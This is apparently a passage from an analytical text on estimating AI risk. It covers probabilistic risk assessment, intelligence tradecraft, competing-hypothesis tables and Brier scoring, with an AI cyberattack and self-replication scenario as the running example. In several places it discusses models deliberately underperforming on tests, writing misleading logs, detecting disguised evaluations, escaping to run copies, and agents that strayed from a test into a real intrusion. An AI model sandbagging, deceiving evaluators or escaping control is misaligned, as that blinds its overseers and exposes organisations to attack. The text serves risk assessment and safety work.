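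The method also assumes that benchmark scores reflect what a model can do. If testers failed to bring out a model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, the risk estimate for every scenario would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it. They believe the method can be extended to loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Estimates for an AI system acting alone would also have no history of past attempts to start from.

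### Bands instead of point estimates

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades to trace how failures lead to accidents. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) modify the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They note that engineers can calculate how often a power network fails from the failure rates of its parts, but that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that no diagram shows. They compare such a system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

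They therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The two methods also differ in where they begin and what they produce.

| | Murray and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A few representative scenarios | A systematic survey of the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances |
| Likelihood | A probability with a range for each step | A broad band for each scenario |
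| Result | A range of annual damage | A report card of risk levels |
| Main danger | Missing an important scenario | Having too many scenarios to assess well |

For an unbuilt AGI, the survey seems a better starting point, because past incidents are a poor guide to which scenarios matter. The bands more accurately reflect what assessors know, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If three factors are each known only to within a factor of ten, their product could span a factor of 1,000. Bands can also exaggerate small changes. The example system's 1.6% would fall in a band from 1% to 10%, and halving the assumed propensity would move it to the band below.

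### The charge of spurious precision

Critics can object that all these models multiply guesses, which produces another guess that only looks like a measurement. It remains a guess even after 10,000 simulation runs, because the runs add no evidence.

Murray and colleagues partly answer this by giving ranges, so the result shows how unsure the experts were about each factor. But the ranges don't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong factors. If experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total damage, the organiser's choice of model has hidden their real disagreement.

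Their other answer, that numerical forecasts can be tested, is more convincing. A forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold fails if losses stay flat, whereas "significantly" is so vague that the forecast can hardly turn out wrong. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers, and to check other predictions against the attack data that security companies collect. Numbers also let assessors see which input matters most, and therefore where a new test would be worth running.

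The history of nuclear safety gives this some support. Critics attacked the first large probabilistic study of American reactors, published in 1975, and regulators withdrew their support for parts of it in January 1979. But it had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, and an accident of that kind happened at Three Mile Island two months later. The study's structure was useful even though its figures were disputed. However, reactor engineers had records of how often valves and pumps fail, and AI assessors have nothing comparable.

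A quick check is to ask the same experts to estimate the overall probability directly, before they see the model's result. Suppose the model gives a 1.6% chance of a lasting population of escaped copies, and the experts say 10%. They may have thought of routes that the model omits, or they may have forgotten how many steps have to succeed. Asking them which of these explains the gap is likely to improve the estimate more than refining any single input.

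## Writing, challenging and scoring the assessment

The layout of an assessment must serve both a busy official who may read only the first page and a rival analyst who may want to check every number. ODNI sets nine standards of tradecraft (analysts' working methods) for all US intelligence agencies, and most of them correspond to a part of the written assessment.

### The order of a sound assessment

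The scope comes first, because the reader can't interpret the ratings without knowing the question, the date and the specification of the system. The main message comes next, since ODNI asks for it at the front, and an assessment with several judgements needs one message drawn from all of them. The key judgements follow as rating entries, with the full wording of any long claim in an annex. They include claims that nobody can test yet, because ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

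After the judgements, the assessor describes the evidence and its quality. The factors ODNI lists include completeness, age, possible deception and the source's motives, all of which apply to AI. A test result from March may be out of date by December, a developer has an interest in how its model scores, and a model may deliberately underperform.

The assessor should list assumptions separately, so that readers can tell them from measurements. Alternative explanations matter most when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would do great damage, and both are true of an unbuilt AGI. The assessor should also report dissenting views separately instead of averaging them with the others. On Iraq's nuclear programme, for example, the State Department's dissent proved more accurate than the majority view.

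Indicators are observations, chosen in advance, that would raise or lower a rating. Choosing them early makes it harder to explain away unwelcome results. The last item, a review date, is not among the nine standards, but it is worth adding because evidence about AI ages quickly. At each review, the assessor should explain what has changed since the previous version and why, as ODNI requires.

Here is a one-page version for the example system. The dissent is invented to show the form.

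| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and date | What could the example system do by hacking, replicating and modifying itself, if it tried? December 2026. |
| System | 1,000 copies, each as capable as a skilled professional, with internet access, $100,000 and no inside help. |
| Main message | The system could very probably take over ordinary companies' networks. It is much less certain that it could defeat a good security team or survive for long outside its operator's control. |
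| Key judgements | Takes over ordinary companies: 90% (very likely). Takes over hardened companies: 50% (roughly even chance). Gets a copy out: 60% (likely). Keeps 100 copies running after a year: 30% (unlikely). Improves its own tools: 85% (very likely). Sustains a loop of self-improvement: 15% (very unlikely). Each figure is the chance that the system succeeds in at least half of its attempts. |
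| Confidence | Moderate for ordinary companies and for tools. Low for everything else. |
| Evidence | Good on attacks from inside a network that nobody is watching. Poor on defenders who respond, on the removal of copies and on self-improvement, where most data come from developers. |
| Assumptions | Defences stay as they were in December 2026. The system can read its own weights; if it can't, the 60% falls to 35%. |
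| Alternative | The copies share so many blind spots that 1,000 achieve little more than ten. The rating for hardened companies would then fall to about 20%. |
| Dissent | One reviewer puts hardened companies at 25%, because a month of activity gives the security team too many chances to notice. |
| Indicators | Up: a current model takes over several hardened networks while people respond. Down: security teams usually stop human testers of equal skill. |
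| Review | 1 June 2027, or within two weeks of any indicator. |

### Challenging the draft

Someone should look for flaws in such a page before it is published. Intelligence agencies teach procedures for this called structured analytic techniques. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as help with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. Three of them suit an AI assessment.

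In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists everything that has to be true for a judgement to hold. For each assumption, they ask what supports it, what contradicts it, whether it used to be true but no longer is, and what would follow if it were wrong.

The 90% rating for ordinary companies, for example, assumes that criminal groups' success against victims they choose predicts success against companies the assessor assigns. If it doesn't, the 95% chance of getting into enough companies might be only 50%, and the rating would fall to about 48%. An assumption that can halve a rating should be stated on the front page or tested separately.

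Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the main judgement. It is easy to arrange, but everyone knows that the advocate is playing a part. The analyst can instead ask someone who really disagrees, such as the panel member with the lowest estimate, to write the objection.

Analysis of competing hypotheses compares several explanations at once. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the procedure in eight steps. The analyst lists all the hypotheses, lists the evidence, and rates in a table how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst then removes items that don't help tell the hypotheses apart and adds up only the negative ratings, so that the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. The last three steps are to check whether the result depends on a few items, report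 the conclusion, and name indicators to watch.

### Competing hypotheses about a failed test

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a 32-step takeover of a simulated network. It may be unable to do this, whatever the testers try. It may be badly elicited, so that it tried but needed a larger budget or better tools. Or it may be unwilling, so that it had what it needed but held back. A model could also be both badly elicited and unwilling, but that would need a fourth column, which is left out to keep the example short.

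In this invented case, the percentages are the assessor's estimates of how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true.

| Evidence | Unable | Badly elicited | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten attempts failed | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Logs show varied attempts and no refusals | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) | −1 (30%) |
| Ten times the token budget raises the average from 9 completed steps to 16 | −1 (20%) | +2 (70%) | −1 (20%) |
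| Scores stay the same when testers disguise the test as ordinary work | +1 (90%) | +1 (80%) | −1 (30%) |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The failures don't help distinguish between the three hypotheses, because all three predict them. "Badly elicited" is the best supported, mainly because of the larger budget. Concluding that "the model lacks this skill" would therefore be premature, and the testers should next raise the budget again.

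The table gives a ranking but no probabilities. To get those, the assessor multiplies a starting probability for each hypothesis by the percentages in its column. Suppose the assessor's figures after the ten failures, but before seeing the other evidence, are 50% for unable, 35% for badly elicited and 15% for unwilling. With the other evidence included, they become 31%, 68% and 1%.

Different starting probabilities can reverse the ranking. If they are 90%, 8% and 2%, perhaps because every similar model has failed with any budget, the result is 78% for "unable" and 22% for "badly elicited". The table would still put "badly elicited" first, since it leaves out starting probabilities. Dhami et al. (2019) criticise the technique for departing from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start out far from equally likely.

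The 1% for "unwilling" is also too low. It is based on treating the logs and the disguised test as independent evidence, but a model that could write convincing logs to hide its ability would probably also recognize the disguised test. If such a model had a 90% chance of scoring the same in the disguised test, the figure would be 3%. That is still small, but the difference might matter to a developer deciding whether to relax its precautions.

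### Whether the techniques improve judgement

US intelligence agencies promoted structured analytic techniques heavily after misjudging Iraq's weapons, but seldom tested them. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reviewed 63 intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014. Only 18 visibly used a technique, and some of those confined it to a box or an appendix. Those 18 considered a broader range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue.

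This is weaker support than it sounds, because a report built around alternative scenarios will discuss alternatives almost by definition, and Artner and colleagues didn't check which reports turned out to be accurate. They call the work a pilot and say many of the reports that didn't use the techniques were excellent.

The older experiments they summarise had mixed results. Structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and did little in the other. Analysing competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people who weren't professional analysts. Devil's advocacy didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. An advocate who argues badly may convince others that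 no good objection exists.

Mandel and colleagues ran a more direct test of the analysis of competing hypotheses. They randomly divided 50 UK intelligence analysts into two groups, trained one group to use the technique and told them to apply it, and let the other group work as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

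| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of how useful each clue was and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that the technique does harm, but it gives no sign that it improves accuracy either. The analysts who used it were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their probabilities were no better. One likely reason is that the technique ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis with four strong items of evidence for it and one strong item against it ranks below one with almost nothing for it and one weak item against it.

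Defenders of the technique can fairly reply that the problem was unusual. The analysts worked alone, received all the evidence at the start and knew it was true, whereas the technique may help most when a group has to sort through incomplete and deceptive information. The analysts also averaged only 14 months of experience. The result is still relevant because an assessment of an AI system also ends in probabilities.

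Simple arithmetic did better than the technique. If an analyst's four probabilities added up to 120%, such as 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. Corrections of this kind cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first few people, and adding a fourth made no statistically detectable difference.

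The techniques are useful for finding what the draft has left out, but the probabilities should come from another method. For the failed test, three people could fill in the table separately, make each person's probabilities add up to 100%, and average the results. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also recommends adding forecasting methods to existing practice without replacing it.

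### A real assessment of AI and hacking

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. It is a useful case because it uses the official UK likelihood terms and enough time has passed to compare its judgements with events. The first six rows of the table are its key judgements, and the last row comes from its main text.

| Judgement | Term | Position in December 2026 |
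|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of intrusions more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly (about 95% or more) | Fits the reported rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 |
| A divide opens between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable | Almost certainly | No agreed measure |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility (about 40% to under 50%) | Depends on an "if" that nobody has measured |
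| AI tools give a wider range of states and other groups the means to intrude | Highly likely (about 80–90%) | Probably true, but the agency set no number of groups |
| The growing use of AI in UK technology gives attackers more to exploit | Almost certainly | Close to true by definition |
| Weak security gives capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI | Almost certainly | Close to true by definition |
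| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely to 2027 (about 25–35%) | Disputable |

Most of the key judgements were unlikely to be wrong. "Almost certainly" is a reasonable term for the claim that AI will go on helping attackers, but a reader in 2025 learned little from it. The judgement about fully automated attacks is the most informative in the document because it had a real chance of being wrong, but NCSC did not include it among the key judgements.

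It is hard to say whether that judgement was wrong. By December 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without human direction, and two of OpenAI's models had taken over a hardened simulated network on every completed run. Someone who reads the judgement as a claim about what AI can do could reasonably say that the event judged unlikely has happened.

But no attacker had deployed the agents at Hugging Face, which had strayed from a test. Nobody was responding to alarms on the simulated network, and people took part in the publicly known criminal attacks. NCSC added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", which suggests that it meant attackers' own operations. On that reading, no public case clearly contradicts its forecast. The phrase "to 2027" is also unclear, since it could mean up to the start or the end of that year.

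The agency did not specify the target, the defences, the amount of human help or the deadline, and a claim has to specify all four before it can be rated. The agency chose its likelihood term carefully, but a reader still can't tell what the term applied to. It also gave no confidence levels, although it did warn that technical surprise was likely.

### "Not years, it is months"

Thirteen months later, the head of the same agency signed a very different document, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Six officials signed it, from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and it was published on 22 June. They wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it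 is months."

The sentence does not give a likelihood, a confidence level or an event. News organisations supplied different events. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, took it to mean that advanced hacking models would be broadly available to the public within the year. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) says that models may be able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months. The agencies wrote neither. The first could come true without the second if defenders updated their systems quickly enough.

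The statement was a call to action, and it should be judged partly as one. It advises installing updates faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access and rehearsing for incidents. These steps are worthwhile at almost any probability, so the executives who read it didn't need an exact figure. A message full of percentages might also have persuaded fewer of them.

In 2025 the UK agency thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The agencies' joint statement doesn't mention that judgement, so nobody outside can tell whether the UK agency had raised its estimate from 30% to 80%, or had kept it and was worried about something else. One more sentence would have made this clear, such as "We now think it likely (55–75%) that by June 2027 a model open to the public will take over a company network without human help." If the agencies had also defined the network and its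 defences, readers could have checked the forecast.

### The Brier score

Once a forecast has a clear outcome, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score. For N forecasts it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

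The middle of the UK range for "unlikely" is 30%. If the event happens, that forecast scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If it doesn't, the score is 0.09. If NCSC had called fully automated attacks "likely", the middle of the range would have been 65%, with a score of 0.12 if the event happened and 0.42 if it didn't. Which term would have scored better therefore depends on what the judgement meant, which is unsettled.

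The squared difference has a useful property, which is that forecasters can't improve their expected score by shading their answers. If an assessor really believes 30%, the expected score from reporting f is

0.3 × (1 − f)² + 0.7 × f²

That comes to 0.21 if the assessor reports 30%, and 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%. Assessors can still get low scores by choosing easy questions, so scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

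### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the best-known test of real intelligence forecasts. It examines forecasts from a Canadian government unit whose 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Two experts from outside the unit later judged the outcomes.

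The 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes had an average Brier score of 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. Someone who gave the share of events in the set that occurred as every forecast would have scored 0.24.

The score splits into three parts, and the split explains where the analysts did well:

B = VI − DI + CI = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

VI is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecaster can't change. DI measures discrimination, or how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. CI measures calibration error, the gap between the stated probabilities and how often events occurred. The analysts' discrimination was excellent and their calibration was good. Most of the remaining error came from too little confidence. The correction that worked best within their own scale changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 10% to 0%.

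*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found good calibration and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. Most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

These results are encouraging about analysts, but they don't carry over easily to an unbuilt AGI. About 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score cleanly, even though the analysts meant to be specific. The forecasts mostly concerned the following year or so, in regions the analysts had studied for a long time. Every rating of the example system is a conditional forecast ("if X happens, Y is likely"), a type that made up 15% of all judgements and that the researchers left out.

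Correcting for underconfidence would be risky too. Pushing the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad towards 0%, for instance, would have made a bad forecast worse. Mandel and Barnes advise against such corrections for any organisation that hasn't first studied its own record.

### Scoring before the system exists

Nobody can settle a claim about the example system until someone builds a system close enough to the specification, which may never happen. Existing models already exceed professionals at some tasks and fall short at others, so people may disagree about whether a new one counts. Someone then has to run enough campaigns to estimate a success rate, and some tests may be too dangerous. The defences will also have changed by then, so testers will need preserved replicas of networks with the products of December 2026, and it would be sensible to build those now.

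In the meantime, the assessor can score forecasts about the indicators. Each forecast needs a deadline, a probability, and the rating the assessor would adopt after either result. Every indicator in the table refers to tests or measurements published by the end of 2027. A forecast is void if nobody carries out the test, because it would otherwise depend partly on testers' budgets.

| Indicator | Chance | Rating it affects | New rating if yes | New rating if no |
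|---|---|---|---|---|
| A current model takes over three different hardened networks from outside in at least half of its runs, while a human team responds | 40% | Hardened companies, 50% | 70% | 37% |
| At least 100 copies of a current model are still running after a month on a closed network, despite a skilled team's efforts to remove them | 25% | Lasting population, 30% | 50% | 23% |
| Independent measurements put the gain in research effort above 15% per ECI point for two models in a row | 10% | Self-improvement loop, 15% | 40% | 12% |

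The figures in each row have to fit together. If q is the chance of the indicator, and p₁ and p₀ are the ratings after a yes and after a no, today's rating p has to be their weighted average:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

In the first row, 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 37% comes to about 50%. An assessor who would go up to 70% after a success but stay at 50% after a failure breaks this rule. Either today's 50% is too low, or a failure should lower the estimate. The estimate on Iraq broke the same rule, because no unsuccessful search could lower it.

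Forecasts about the indicators can be scored within about a year. The 40% forecast for the first indicator will score 0.36 if it occurs and 0.16 if it doesn't. A single score is weak evidence of an assessor's skill. A perfectly calibrated assessor who makes only 70% forecasts will average 0.21 in the long run, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. After ten forecasts, luck typically moves the average by about 0.06 in either direction, which is more than the 0.04 difference between these two assessors. After 100 forecasts, luck moves it by about 0.02.

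One assessment won't produce 100 indicators, so developers and government bodies would have to pool the forecasts from many assessments. They would need more than 100 because AI results tend to arrive together. One unusually strong model could settle a dozen forecasts in the same week, and together those would provide little more evidence about the forecasters' accuracy than a single result.

A good record on indicators would still support the ratings only indirectly, because the link between an indicator and the final claim is a judgement. The two right-hand columns of the table at least show that judgement so that critics can challenge it.
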